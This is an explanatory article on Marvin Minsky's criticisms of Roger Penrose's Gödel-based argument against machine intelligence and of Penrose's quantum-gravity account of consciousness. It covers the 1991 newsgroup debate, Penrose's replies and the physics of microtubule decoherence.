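# Marvin Minsky's rejection of Roger Penrose's arguments against machine intelligence

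## Penrose's case that the mind is not a computer

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computer program can reproduce human understanding. He used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that mathematicians do something no computation can do. He then concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no existing theory describes. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, rejected both steps in scattered remarks and papers, but he is not known to have written a full review of either book.

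Penrose became known for his work in general relativity, including work with Stephen Hawking on singularities, and won half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics. Minsky (1927–2016) founded the AI laboratory at MIT in 1970 and also worked in mathematics, psychology and robotics.

### How the quarrel began

Penrose had wanted for years to write a semi-popular book about modern physics and mathematics. Penrose (1996), in *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, recalled that he finally started after watching an episode of the BBC science series "Horizon", in which Minsky and others made "rather extreme and outrageous statements". He felt his own view of the mind had never appeared in print, and that it would give the book a focus.

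It is not certain which edition he saw. Penrose gave a further clue in an interview with the Polish journalist Piotr Szymczak, titled *Kto skonstruuje myślącą istotę, będzie miał wszystkie prawa i obowiązki Boga* ("Whoever constructs a thinking being will have all the rights and duties of God"). He named the computer scientist Edward Fredkin alongside Minsky. He remembered them as very sure of themselves, and as predicting that within a few years computers would do everything people do, only much faster.

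Fredkin's name points to "Better Mind the Computer", which the BBC broadcast on 21 March 1983. An archive clip, the BBC's *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982* (1982), has "horizon_bettermind" in its file name. In it, Fredkin ranks the appearance of artificial intelligence with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life as one of three great events. The clip's label gives the date as 21 March 1982, exactly a year before the broadcast, so one of the two years is probably wrong. The BBC's *The Learning Machine*, an archive entry for a programme about computers in education, supports 1983, since it gives that year for a clip of Fredkin predicting that computers would keep people as pets.

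This identification is uncertain. Penrose told Szymczak he saw the programme in the late 1980s, which would better fit the "Horizon" edition "Thinking" (22 February 1988), and the Fredkin clip is not evidence that Minsky took part. "Better Mind the Computer" is still the best guess, but what Minsky said in the programme is unknown.

The story of how Penrose's book began often includes the phrase that the brain is "just a computer made of meat". In Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), the journalist Steve Paulson wrote that a BBC interview with Minsky prompted the book and that Minsky had "famously pronounced" these words. Paulson did not say that Minsky used them in the interview, so they can be treated only as a reported remark. Minsky's published writing at the time was calmer. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) began with the common belief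 that a machine which seems to think is only producing a superficial imitation of human intelligence, and asked why people hold it.

### The view Penrose attacked

In a summary of the first book for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Penrose (1990) said he was arguing against strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind. He named Minsky as its proponent, citing a work from 1968.

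Penrose also disagreed with the best-known critic of strong AI, the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself locked in a room, following a program's rules by hand to produce sensible answers to questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He would still understand no Chinese, and he concluded that a computer running the program would not understand any either. But Searle accepted that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does. Penrose denied this because he thought some of what conscious people do is non-computable, which means that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer running a program) can determine the outcome in every case.

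Penrose's position concerns what computers can do as well as whether they have inner experience. He guessed that no computer of the present kind could properly pass the Turing test, "at least not in the foreseeable future". In the test, an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Penrose also thought that passing would be fairly strong evidence of a mind.

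Most of *The Emperor's New Mind* is exposition that Penrose regarded as uncontroversial. He covers Turing machines, the Mandelbrot set, Gödel's theorem, classical and quantum physics, cosmology and the structure of the brain, because he thought nobody could make progress on the mind without the mathematics and physics.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In the early twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others hoped to fit all legitimate mathematical reasoning into such systems. They wanted a system to be complete, meaning that it proves every true statement in its area, and consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.

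Gödel showed that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot be complete. He gave every formula and every proof a number, so that "proof number y proves formula number x" becomes a relation between two whole numbers, which anyone can check by calculation. He used this relation to construct, for any such system F, an arithmetical statement G that amounts to "no number is the number of a proof of G in F". G is called the Gödel sentence of F.

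Suppose F proved G. That proof would have a number, and F is strong enough to check it, so F would also prove that such a number exists. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

The theorem's other half, about the negation of G, requires a stronger assumption than consistency. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman pointed out that Penrose needs only the half given here.

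Penrose learned the theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge, in a course by a logician named Steen. He said in the *Roger Penrose* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had worried beforehand that Gödel had found mathematical truths nobody could ever prove. Steen instead explained that people accept a system's proofs because they have looked at its rules and understood why they lead only to truths, and that anyone who trusts the rules for this reason has just as much reason to accept G, which the rules cannot prove.

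### The proof with Turing machines

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose stated the theorem in terms of computations. A Turing machine has a finite list of instructions and reads and writes marks on an unlimited tape. Some of its computations halt and others run forever. Penrose gave Szymczak the example of a machine that searches for two even numbers with an odd sum. The machine never stops, but a person sees at once that the search can't succeed.

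The programs can be numbered, with C_q(n) denoting the computation that program number q performs on the number n. Let A be a procedure for finding computations that never halt. A takes a pair (q, n), and if it halts, that counts as the verdict that C_q(n) never halts. A may also run forever and give no verdict. The only requirement is that A be sound, meaning that whenever it halts on (q, n), C_q(n) really never halts.

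1. Give A the same number twice. If A halts on (n, n), then C_n(n) never halts.
2. What A does on (n, n) depends on n alone. It is therefore a computation on a single number, and some program in the list performs it. Let k be that program's number, so that for every n, A's run on (n, n) is the computation C_k(n).
3. Set n = k. A's run on (k, k) is now C_k(k).
4. Suppose this run halts. Since A is sound, C_k(k) never halts. But C_k(k) is the very run that has just halted, which is a contradiction. So the run does not halt.

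C_k(k) therefore never halts, but A never determines this, because running A to check C_k(k) is the same computation as C_k(k). Anyone who has A's program can work out k and write down C_k(k).

Feferman accepted Penrose's statement of the theorem and described the proof as a variant of the diagonal argument that goes back to Turing in 1937. The statement "C_k(k) never halts" serves as the Gödel sentence. Feferman credited Hilbert with the observation that consistency is enough to guarantee soundness for statements of this kind. If a system proved that a computation never halts when it does halt, the system could also prove that it halts by carrying out the computation to its end, and so would be inconsistent.

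The result shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every computation, whether it halts. Penrose himself warned against concluding that there are particular computations whose halting is impossible to decide. For any single computation, either the program that just prints "yes" or the program that just prints "no" gives the right answer. Adding the missing verdict to A by hand does not help, because the enlarged procedure has a different k, and the proof applies to it again.

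### From the theorem to people

Penrose extended the proof from programs to people by assuming that A contains every method mathematicians can use to establish that a computation never halts, and that they know A is their procedure and know it is sound. They can then follow the four steps to conclude that C_k(k) never halts. A does not reach that conclusion, so it does not contain all their methods, contrary to the assumption. Penrose inferred that no procedure mathematicians could know to be sound can account for what they do.

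The philosopher J. R. Lucas had made essentially this argument in 1961, in "Minds, Machines and Gödel". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas matched any machine that produces truths of arithmetic with a formal system, found the system's Gödel sentence, and claimed that a person can see that the sentence is true but the machine cannot produce it. He offered this as a method for refuting each proposed machine in turn, including machines that have had their old Gödel sentences added. The reasoning Lucas and Penrose share is usually called the Gödel argument.

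Much depends on what exactly the person sees. The proof establishes a conditional: *if* A is sound, then C_k(k) never halts. A machine can prove that too. Feferman's account of the theorem includes the fact that ordinary formal arithmetic proves the link between a system's consistency and its Gödel sentence. The person gets ahead of the machine only by being entitled to drop the "if", and that takes some substantial premises:

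- Mathematicians' reasoning is sound. If it is not, A could be their procedure and still halt on (k, k). It would then have given a false verdict, and nothing in the theorem rules that out.
- They can know which procedure they are using. Without A's program they have no way to find k, and so no particular statement on which to outdo A.
- They can know that this procedure is sound. Otherwise they are left holding the conditional, just like the machine.

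The premises about knowledge are easy to accept for a small textbook system, because a logician can read through the rules and see why each is safe. Steen described this case to his students. The Gödel argument extends it to all of a mathematician's thinking, but this extension does not follow from the theorem.

### From mathematics to physics

Penrose considered the mind part of nature. In the 1990 summary, he reasoned that because brains are physical objects, some physical process in the brain must be non-computable if conscious thought is. He could not find such a process in any existing theory.

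A process can be non-computable and still be deterministic and mathematically describable. Penrose illustrated this with a toy universe based on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a general method of telling whether algebraic equations have whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no computation can do this for all such equations. The toy universe's successive states depend on the answers, so its future is completely fixed, but no computer could predict it.

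Penrose looked for non-computable physics at the border between the quantum physics of small things and the classical physics of everyday ones. Standard quantum theory brings in chance at that point, and he expected a future theory to replace the chance with something non-computable. This was part of his proposal of objective reduction, in which quantum superpositions collapse by themselves through a gravitational effect. He argued on purely physical grounds that standard quantum theory needs to be replaced in this way, though he conceded that most physicists seemed to disagree. But his reasons for expecting the new theory to be non-computable, and for giving it a role in thought, depend largely on the Gödel argument.

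When Szymczak pressed him, Penrose granted that proving theorems does not strictly imply being conscious. But he believed that understanding requires awareness, and he concentrated on mathematics because it was the easiest case to study. He did not rule out that someone might one day build a conscious device that uses the missing physics, though he preferred not to call such a device a machine.

### What the second book added

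The first book drew fierce criticism. Penrose told Szymczak that researchers in artificial intelligence reacted worst, and that many critics attacked a view he did not hold. According to the Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he wrote *Shadows of the Mind* to deal with such "misunderstandings". The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, thought the later book restated the same central argument.

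The book is narrower than its predecessor and has two parts. In the first, Penrose set out the Gödel argument at much greater length, replied to a long series of objections, and added a further version of the argument. In the second, he looked for the missing physics, and now proposed microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, as a possible site for it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that people think with "bottom-up" procedures, which improve through experience, instead of "top-down" ones designed to solve a particular problem. Penrose replied that the Gödel argument covers both. He is right about the theorem, because a learning program is still a program and the proof does not depend on how A reaches its verdicts. But the premise that A is known to be sound is much harder to grant for a learning program, because a procedure produced by years of trial and error has no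 short list of rules that anyone could read through and approve.

Penrose had hoped the second book would clear things up, but he told Szymczak that it caused even more misunderstanding than the first and that he gave up trying.

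## Minsky's answer to the Gödel argument: a thinking machine need not be consistent

Minsky's known criticisms of Penrose come from two texts from 1991, between Penrose's two books. One is a message posted on 21 January to comp.ai.philosophy, an online discussion group on Usenet. The other is "Conscious Machines", a paper for the National Research Council of Canada's 75th anniversary symposium that June. Later summaries attribute to the paper the argument that people can believe false things, so their mathematical understanding need not be consistent.

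The paper has had few readers. McCarty (2003), in *Minsky on models*, shared a link to it with a mailing list of humanities scholars, but he was interested in a remark about how quickly computers let researchers test and discard models. MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography*, which covers only a selection of Minsky's work, lists neither the paper nor any review of Penrose. No comment by Minsky on *Shadows of the Mind* is known.

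### The newsgroup thread

The philosopher David Chalmers, then at Indiana University, started the thread because the group had gone quiet. He stated the Gödel argument in terms of a sentence that a given Turing machine cannot prove, and invited everybody to give "the decisive refutation".

In a reply of 16 January, McDermott (1991) asked what it means for an arbitrary Turing machine to prove something, since it only passes from one state to the next, whereas a formal system proves theorems. The literal translation of Gödel's result is then that the machine never reaches some states, and McDermott saw no reason why that should matter. If the comparison is with formal arithmetic instead, he thought people obviously differ from any such system, if only because they are not consistent.

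Chalmers (1991) considered human inconsistency a "red herring" and, in a reply of 18 January, proposed to idealize it away. He imagined taking a machine that simulates the judgment of one mathematician, or of many, and converting it into an axiomatic system that generates exactly the arithmetical statements they would accept. The system is assumed to be consistent, and it contains ordinary arithmetic because mathematicians can apply the usual axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies to it. Chalmers did not believe the Gödel argument either, but he suspected that its fault lay in how people "see" that a system is consistent.

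The next day, in a further reply, McDermott (1991) attacked the conversion of a Turing machine into a formal system. The standard conversion produces a system whose theorems describe the machine's states and the marks on its tape. These theorems are not about mathematics, even if the machine prints mathematical conjectures. McDermott said that Minsky had pointed this out to him years before.

The point concerns Lucas's explicit premise that being a concrete instance of a formal system is essential to being a machine. From this he concluded that Gödel's theorem must apply to any machine that is consistent and can do simple arithmetic. McDermott could agree that every machine has a formal system that describes it, but it doesn't follow that the theorems of that system are the machine's mathematical opinions.

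### Minsky's post

In *Re: Minds, machines, and Godel*, Minsky (1991) began with Gödel's theorem that a system strong enough to express arithmetic is either incomplete or inconsistent. He thought arithmetic mattered here only because Gödel's numbering uses it to express statements about the system's own proofs. Other methods would also work. The logician Raymond Smullyan used strings of letters, and the programming language Lisp lets a program quote pieces of code and treat them as data.

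The important ingredient is self-reference, the ability of a system to represent and reason about its own statements or processes. Self-reference had already caused trouble for logicians. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic, but Russell found a contradiction in his system by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Russell's remedy, the theory of types, sorts sets into levels and forbids a set from containing anything from its own level.

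According to Minsky, logicians still wanted to make the forbidden deductions, so they kept inventing devices to collapse the levels again. Some of these devices had shown no flaw for many years, but none was obviously consistent. He counted Frege, Russell and the later logician W. V. Quine among the "brave pioneers" who risked inconsistency and made mistakes. He thought the risk was worth taking because thinking freely about one's own thinking may be indispensable for good discoveries.

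He then argued that a machine needs almost nothing to have this ability. If it has an input and an output, it needs only a quotation trick. A spelling checker can check its own source code without any trouble, but Minsky expected "lots of trouble" when an interpreter, which is a program that carries out other programs, is set to interpret itself. A designer could try to block every process that comes too close to self-reference, but the resulting machine would be unable to think about Gödel's theorem at all.

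Minsky also answered the idea that a mathematician can always step outside the system. Each failed theory in the history of logic led to a new formulation, so he compared the community of logicians to what mathematicians call a creative set. Such a set has a mechanical method that takes any program for listing things outside the set and finds one the program missed. Penrose's proof contains an example, because anyone with the program of a sound procedure A can calculate the number k for which A gives no verdict. A single Turing machine can do this repeatedly, producing a new theory each time.

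This last example shows that machines, as well as people, can move from a system to a stronger one, but it does not defeat Penrose on its own. The machine that keeps replacing its theories is still one program. If all its conclusions are true, it has its own Gödel sentence, which it never derives, however many theories it goes through. To escape the theorem altogether, Minsky needs the machine to be fallible.

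Minsky added that an outside observer can view such a machine either as a circuit that generates strings of symbols, in which case "true" is the wrong word for its output, or as a formal system that is incomplete or inconsistent. He joked that he regarded Penrose in both ways from moment to moment.

The post ends with a guess at Penrose's "hidden agenda": machines are logical and consistent, so they cannot be self-referent, but people are self-referent, so they cannot be machines. This is unfair to Penrose, whose argument relies on the fact that formal systems can encode statements about their own proofs, and whose imaginary robots in *Shadows of the Mind* understand Gödel's theorem. The first inference is also invalid, since a consistent system can refer to its own proofs, though it is then incomplete. The danger Minsky described comes with a freer kind of self-reference, in which a system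 may assume anything about itself, including that it is right.

McDermott had suspected that Minsky saw inconsistency as a hallmark of inferential power, whereas he saw it as an unavoidable bug. Minsky replied that they agreed it was a bug. He had meant only that the freedom that leads to inconsistency was worth having, not that inconsistency was a virtue in itself.

### A procedure that makes mistakes

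A crude program can show which premise fails. Suppose that the procedure A from Penrose's proof, given a pair of numbers (q, n), works like this:

1. It runs C_q(n) for a million steps.
2. If C_q(n) is still going, A halts, and so gives the verdict that C_q(n) never halts.
3. If C_q(n) has already halted, A goes into an endless loop and gives no verdict.

A is right about the search for two even numbers with an odd sum, but wrong about a program that counts to ten million and stops.

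As before, there is a k for which A's run on (k, k) is the computation C_k(k). On this input, A imitates the first million steps of its own run. The imitation takes at least as long as the steps it imitates, so the imitated run is still going after a million steps. A therefore halts with the verdict that C_k(k) never halts, which is false because C_k(k) is the run that has just halted.

This outcome was a contradiction in Penrose's proof because the proof assumed that A was sound. Here A is unsound, so the outcome is only an error. The fourth step, which used soundness to rule out halting, fails, but the rest of the proof still holds. The statement "C_k(k) never halts" is now false, so a mathematician who trusted A and followed Penrose's steps to the end would have "seen" that a false statement was true.

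McDermott had described a much better machine of the same kind in his post of 19 January. It uses techniques of varying reliability, such as diagrams and informal set theory, and prints the conclusions that survive all attempts to disprove them. If a counterexample or a gap in the proof turns up later, the machine prints a retraction. The conclusions it has reached after some fixed number of steps can be written as a formal system, but that system is unsound. A formal system can instead describe the machine's states, but then it isn't about mathematics. McDermott concluded that Gödel's argument applies to neither system. He answered the complaint that nobody should trust such a mathematician by saying that people are untrustworthy too.

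He also distinguished error from inconsistency more carefully than Minsky did. A mathematician who withdraws a false claim before asserting its opposite has been mistaken but not inconsistent. Formal arithmetic has no way to withdraw a theorem. Minsky's claim that a thinking machine need not be consistent is therefore best read as the claim that it need not be sound.

### Are the errors beside the point?

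Penrose (1996) answered this objection, though not Minsky by name, in a reply in the journal *Psyche* to nine reviewers of *Shadows of the Mind*. He accepted that individual mathematicians often make errors, but said this was not the point because the errors are correctable. With enough time and perseverance, mathematicians can normally tell whether an argument meets an impersonal standard. His claim concerned this ideal, meaning everything that human understanding could in principle establish about which computations never halt. He thought no computation could capture these "unassailable" conclusions.

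He made a large concession, writing that it might seem "not unreasonable" that mathematicians are entirely computational even though the ideal they strive for is beyond computation. But he found it hard to explain how entirely computational mathematicians could strive for that ideal and come close to it.

A small change to the impatient program shows that this is at least possible. The changed program still announces "never halts" after a million steps, but it keeps running the computation and withdraws the announcement if the computation stops. Every computation then gets the right verdict in the end, because the announcement stands forever only if the computation never halts. No Turing machine can print a list of exactly the announcements that will stand, since that would be a list of all the computations that never halt. So an ordinary program whose errors can all be corrected can approach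 a non-computable ideal.

This program understands nothing, and nobody reading its output can tell which of the announcements it has not withdrawn are final. Penrose could reply that mathematicians do know when they have finished, because they have a proof and can see that it is right. The disagreement is then over whether "unassailable" describes a guarantee or a very strong conviction. Mathematicians once accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose classed both this and Frege's system as correctable errors, and noted that Kempe's attempt supplied an important ingredient of the proof that succeeded in 1976. That seems right, and Minsky said much the same about the pioneers. But until the error was found, Kempe's proof felt to those who accepted it like any other proof.

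Penrose also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse, since nearly all of it depends on mathematics. This argument is not enough to make his case, because science needs mathematics to be reliable only in the parts it uses, and it survived when Frege's system turned out to be inconsistent.

The other reply is more technical. The robots in *Shadows of the Mind* mark certain conclusions as beyond doubt. Penrose argued that only a finite set of these matters, and that errors could rescue the computational view only if something like a "conspiracy" stopped every computational procedure from weeding them out of this set. A defender of Minsky can answer that no conspiracy is necessary. Some program does pick out exactly the true statements in any finite set, but the robots would need to know which program that is before relying on it, and they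 cannot tell if there are errors they cannot recognize.

Penrose also doubted that natural selection could have produced a sound algorithm that covers everything mathematicians can establish, since our remote ancestors had no use for one. Minsky did not think the brain contained anything like that. In *Smart Machines*, a chapter that does not mention Penrose, Minsky (1996) called the mind a collection of "kludges", improvised fixes that evolution added one after another, many of them to correct the faults of earlier ones.

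The chapter bases this on experience with robots. In the 1960s Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert tried to build a machine that could see and handle objects. Some researchers had it look for the edges of an object, which failed when edges were hidden or faint. Others had it look for surfaces, which was also unreliable. Combining several methods made the robot more robust, but never fully reliable. Minsky concluded that working "perfectly" makes sense only in a closed world whose assumptions never change, and that people do well because they notice when one method fails and switch to another. On this view, good thinking comes from managing unreliable methods, so there is no reason to expect it to rest on a sound procedure.

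### Does the answer concede too much?

Chalmers still disliked the appeal to error four years after the thread. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), he granted that a defender of AI could hold that human reasoning is unsound even when idealized. But he argued that if this were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, no sound formal system could duplicate certain parts of our arithmetical ability. People would need to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true, which he found implausible. He had some sympathy for the idea that people have a sound underlying competence and sometimes perform below it, and he wanted a reply to Penrose that would work even if this were true.

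Minsky's position has a partial answer. A machine that is allowed to be wrong can easily assert truths that no sound system can match. For example, a program that prints "this computation never halts" about every computation asserts all the true statements of that kind, which no sound program can do, but it is useless for mathematics because it asserts all the false ones too. So the conclusion Chalmers found remarkable can hold for a dull reason. Proving a particular Gödel sentence doesn't require unsoundness either, because adding a sound system's Gödel sentence as an axiom gives another sound system, which proves that sentence at once. In any case, Minsky claimed that self-reference produces the discoveries and brings a risk of error.

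But the answer works only for people who accept that even the competence underlying human reasoning is fallible. Someone who believes that this competence is sound, as Penrose does, can dismiss every example of a mistake as a slip in performance, and Minsky's post gives that person no further reason to reject the Gödel argument. Chalmers's alternative does give one, because a sound machine may be unable to establish that it is sound. It can then conclude only "if I am sound, my Gödel sentence is true", as the theorem predicts.

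Minsky's and Chalmers's replies are compatible because they deny different premises. Minsky denies that mathematicians' reasoning is sound, and Chalmers denies that they could know it to be sound. Either denial is enough to block Penrose's argument. Chalmers's reply is safer in a debate because it grants Penrose more, but Minsky's is probably closer to how people actually do mathematics. Penrose said that none of his nine reviewers had disputed his conclusion that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound. Minsky could accept even that conclusion, because nobody can know an unsound algorithm to be sound.

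### Fallible machines that prove theorems

The AI mathematics of 2025 and 2026 works much as McDermott and Minsky imagined. Language models generate proofs, many of them wrong. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, can then reject the wrong ones.

This is good evidence for Minsky's picture of discovery. The part of the system that generates ideas is neither sound nor consistent, but it still finds new mathematics because something else catches its errors. This also counts against the impression that a machine can only derive routine consequences of its rules, which probably gives the Gödel argument some of its appeal.

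Proving theorems in Lean does not test whether human understanding is non-computable. A proof that Lean accepts is a derivation in a formal system, so a program that tried every possible string of symbols would eventually find it, though the search could take impractically long. Penrose never denied that a computer could settle any particular problem. He claimed that no single procedure that people could know to be sound contains all their methods, and no list of solved problems, however long, can refute that. People also trust Lean's rules because they have thought about what the rules mean, which Penrose believed no computation could do.

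## Minsky's objection to explaining consciousness by new physics

If Minsky's answer to the Gödel argument works, Penrose loses his main reason for looking for non-computable physics in the brain. Minsky also had an independent objection, which was that a new basic law of physics is the wrong kind of thing to look for to explain consciousness.

### Penrose's proposal

In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of several possible locations. The superposition evolves without randomness until a measurement magnifies it to everyday size, and then the particle is found in a single location, apparently by chance. Penrose regarded this account as a stopgap and expected non-computable physics to replace chance in the last step. He thought this physics would operate throughout nature and usually make no difference, but that conscious brains would make use of it.

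Objective reduction is his proposal for when a superposition collapses. The alternatives in a superposition put mass in different places, and mass curves spacetime, so the superposition combines different spacetime geometries. Penrose argued that such a combination is unstable and lasts for roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E

Here τ is the time before collapse, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two alternatives' mass distributions. More displaced mass means a larger E and a faster collapse. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that the Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi reached the same formula by a different route.

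*The Emperor's New Mind* did not say where in the brain this might happen. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, read it and wrote to Penrose that he didn't seem to know about microtubules. These tubes are made of a protein called tubulin, and each tubulin molecule can take two states of electric polarization, like the 0 and 1 of a computer. Penrose thought that ordinary nerve signals disturb their surroundings too much to stay in superposition, but that the inside of a microtubule might be isolated enough. The resulting theory also requires the quantum activity to extend across many neurons. It is called orchestrated objective reduction because the microtubules are supposed to organize the collapses.

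Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński give a collapse time of 500 milliseconds for a billion tubulins in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. They equate a billion tubulins with about a thousand neurons, if a tenth of each neuron's tubulin takes part. By the formula, E is then about 2 × 10⁻³⁴ joules, over a thousand trillion times less than the energy of one photon of visible light. If each tubulin adds the same amount to E, ten billion would collapse in 50 milliseconds, and a single one would take about 16 years.

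Penrose's proposal requires the collapse itself to be non-computable, and he stressed that it is not a theory of the brain as a quantum computer. A quantum computer superposes many computations and can be much faster at some tasks, but it does nothing non-computable. If experimenters found quantum computing in microtubules, a Turing machine could still imitate it, however slowly, and Minsky could still call the brain a machine. Penrose had no theory of how collapse could be non-computable and expected one only in "the distant future".

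### A new principle or "the real detail"

In his January 1991 newsgroup post, Minsky called the muddle about consciousness the "most obnoxious part" of Penrose's book. He complained that Penrose treated consciousness as a "primitive mystery" and felt no obligation to say anything substantial about the phenomena people use the word for. He suspected this was one reason Penrose turned to undiscovered physics. Minsky himself guessed that the most prominent aspect of consciousness is an ability to manipulate descriptions of one's own recent mental activities.

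The best-known version of the objection comes from "Conscious Machines", Minsky's symposium paper of that June, but it is mostly quoted second-hand. The blog post *The Thinknet Project. Footnote* (2015), for example, takes it from Wikipedia. In the quoted lines, Minsky warned that the search for explanations goes wrong when scientists look only for new basic principles "instead of attacking the real detail". He saw this mistake in Penrose's search for a principle of physics that would account for consciousness.

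Minsky also called the book an "air sandwich" in the post. In his parody, Penrose promises to show that machines can't think, fills hundreds of pages with "irrelevant mathematical autobiography", and then announces that he has shown it. This is unfair as a description of the whole book, because the Gödel argument has definite premises, readers need the chapters on Turing machines to follow it, and Minsky spent most of the post answering it.

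The jibe is fairer as a criticism of what Penrose says about consciousness in the book. He doesn't explain how a non-computable process in the brain, even if there is one, would help anyone notice a sound or remember a name. He told Nautilus that he had finished the book "without really knowing what I was doing", before Hameroff supplied the biology in a letter.

Minsky wrote the post before the microtubule theory existed, so he could not have addressed it. The theory gives many details, including a protein, an energy and a collapse time, but these concern the physics, whereas Minsky wanted an account of the mental processes. The review *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) still finds a significant gap between the theory and cognition, perception and self-awareness.

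Minsky returned to the subject briefly in *Consciousness* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*. In it, an imaginary physicist suggests that brains use unknown laws, perhaps connected with gravity, that nobody can build into machinery. A note cites "Penrose's book" without a title. Minsky replies that the physicist's argument assumes its own conclusion, that all the marvels of consciousness have a single source.

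Penrose used the Gödel argument to support his claim that the brain uses unknown laws, rather than simply assuming it. But that argument concerns mathematical understanding, and he extended it to consciousness because he believed that understanding requires awareness. Minsky's reply is strongest against this extension. If "consciousness" covers many different processes, a proof that one of them is non-computable would reveal little about the others, such as pain or attention.

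### Unpacking the suitcase

Minsky instead treated "consciousness" as a suitcase word, a single name for many different processes. He developed this view in later work that mostly does not mention Penrose. In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, Minsky (1998) distinguished two reasons why something can seem impossible to explain. It may be elementary, as gravity seemed before Einstein, or it may be so complicated that nobody knows where to begin. He put consciousness in the second group and guessed that it involves 40 or 50 interacting mechanisms.

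Minsky thought psychologists suffered from "physics envy". He recalled in an interview that physics had made its great progress by explaining an enormous range of things with Newton's three laws or Maxwell's four equations. He and Papert suspected that the mind was different and worked in many ways at once.

Minsky gave different numbers of mechanisms on different occasions. He told Nautilus there were 20 or 30 important processes, and in another interview he described consciousness as about 20 things people do when they get into trouble. Neither figure was an actual count. The 2005 draft gives a more concrete example, in which a woman named Joan is crossing a street when she hears a car, hesitates, runs, and later thinks about the risk she took with her injured knee. Minsky listed 27 things she did, including recognizing the sound, imagining possible futures, choosing between them, and wondering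 what her friends would have thought.

If these are so different, it is odd that consciousness seems like one thing. Minsky suggested that when ordinary thinking meets an obstacle, the brain starts up high-level processes with four features:

- They use recent memories. No part of the brain can know what the rest is doing at this instant, so any report about one's own thoughts relies on records of a moment ago.
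- They are mostly serial. Hard problems compete for the same limited resources, so people have to work through them one step at a time.
- They use symbolic descriptions. A description such as "this block supports that one" lets other parts of the brain make predictions, which the bare strength of a connection does not.
- They use self-models, which are simplified representations of one's own body, goals and abilities.

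If the brain also has a detector that responds when all four are present, people might attach words like "awareness" to its signal and then imagine that it detects a single thing that causes all the activity. Minsky admitted that other people might choose different features, and he did not insist that such a detector is involved in everything called consciousness.

This is a design sketch without experimental support, and part of it is outdated. Minsky thought neural networks could not support reflective tasks because they store information as numbers that other processes can hardly use. Language models are neural networks, and they now write out symbolic descriptions and reason with them. That undermines his claim about neural networks, but not the idea that consciousness has several parts.

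### Would this explain experience?

An obvious objection is that a list of mechanisms leaves out experience itself. Minsky quoted Chalmers, who asked why processing information from the eyes and ears should come with the experience of deep blue or middle C. Minsky answered that Chalmers treated experience as plain and direct, needing a single compact explanation, when "experience" is another suitcase word that covers many different mental processes.

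In the 1998 talk, Minsky applied this idea to pain. He said that pain makes removing its cause the most urgent goal, disrupts longer-term plans, and brings frustration and worry. He imagined a dualist objecting that this describes what hurting does to the mind but not how it feels, and replied that these changes, together with the mind's clumsy attempts to represent them, are what hurting is. He argued that feelings seem simple because the parts of the mind that try to explain them have no access to the machinery that produces them.

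Minsky also considered the argument that a machine could be physically identical to a person but have no feelings. He replied that to know this is logically possible, one would first have to prove that no theory of brain processes could explain feeling, which is the point in dispute. This is a good defence, but it does not establish his own view. He gave a plausible reason why people would find feelings mysterious even if feelings were only brain processes, but he did not explain why disrupted plans should feel like anything.

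Even if superpositions of tubulins collapse in a non-computable way, it is still unclear why the collapse should feel like anything. Penrose told Nautilus that an element of "proto-consciousness" occurs whenever a superposition resolves itself, even in a speck of dust. This adds experience to the physics as an assumption without explaining it.

### Can superpositions survive in microtubules?

The microtubule theory also faces a physical problem called decoherence. Particles around a superposed object react differently to each of its possible positions, and so carry away information about where it is. This destroys the superposition for practical purposes. For Penrose's mechanism to work, the tubulins must avoid decoherence until gravity has time to act.

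Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long a quantum superposition in a microtubule would last. He considered a kink, a place where the polarization of the tubulins reverses, which travels along the microtubule and carries about a thousand units of electric charge. He assumed the kink was in a superposition of two positions, separated by more than the microtubule's 24-nanometre width, and calculated how quickly the electric force between the kink and the nearest ion would destroy the superposition. He got about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second. He left out collisions with water and the effects of about a thousand other nearby ions, all of which would shorten the time.

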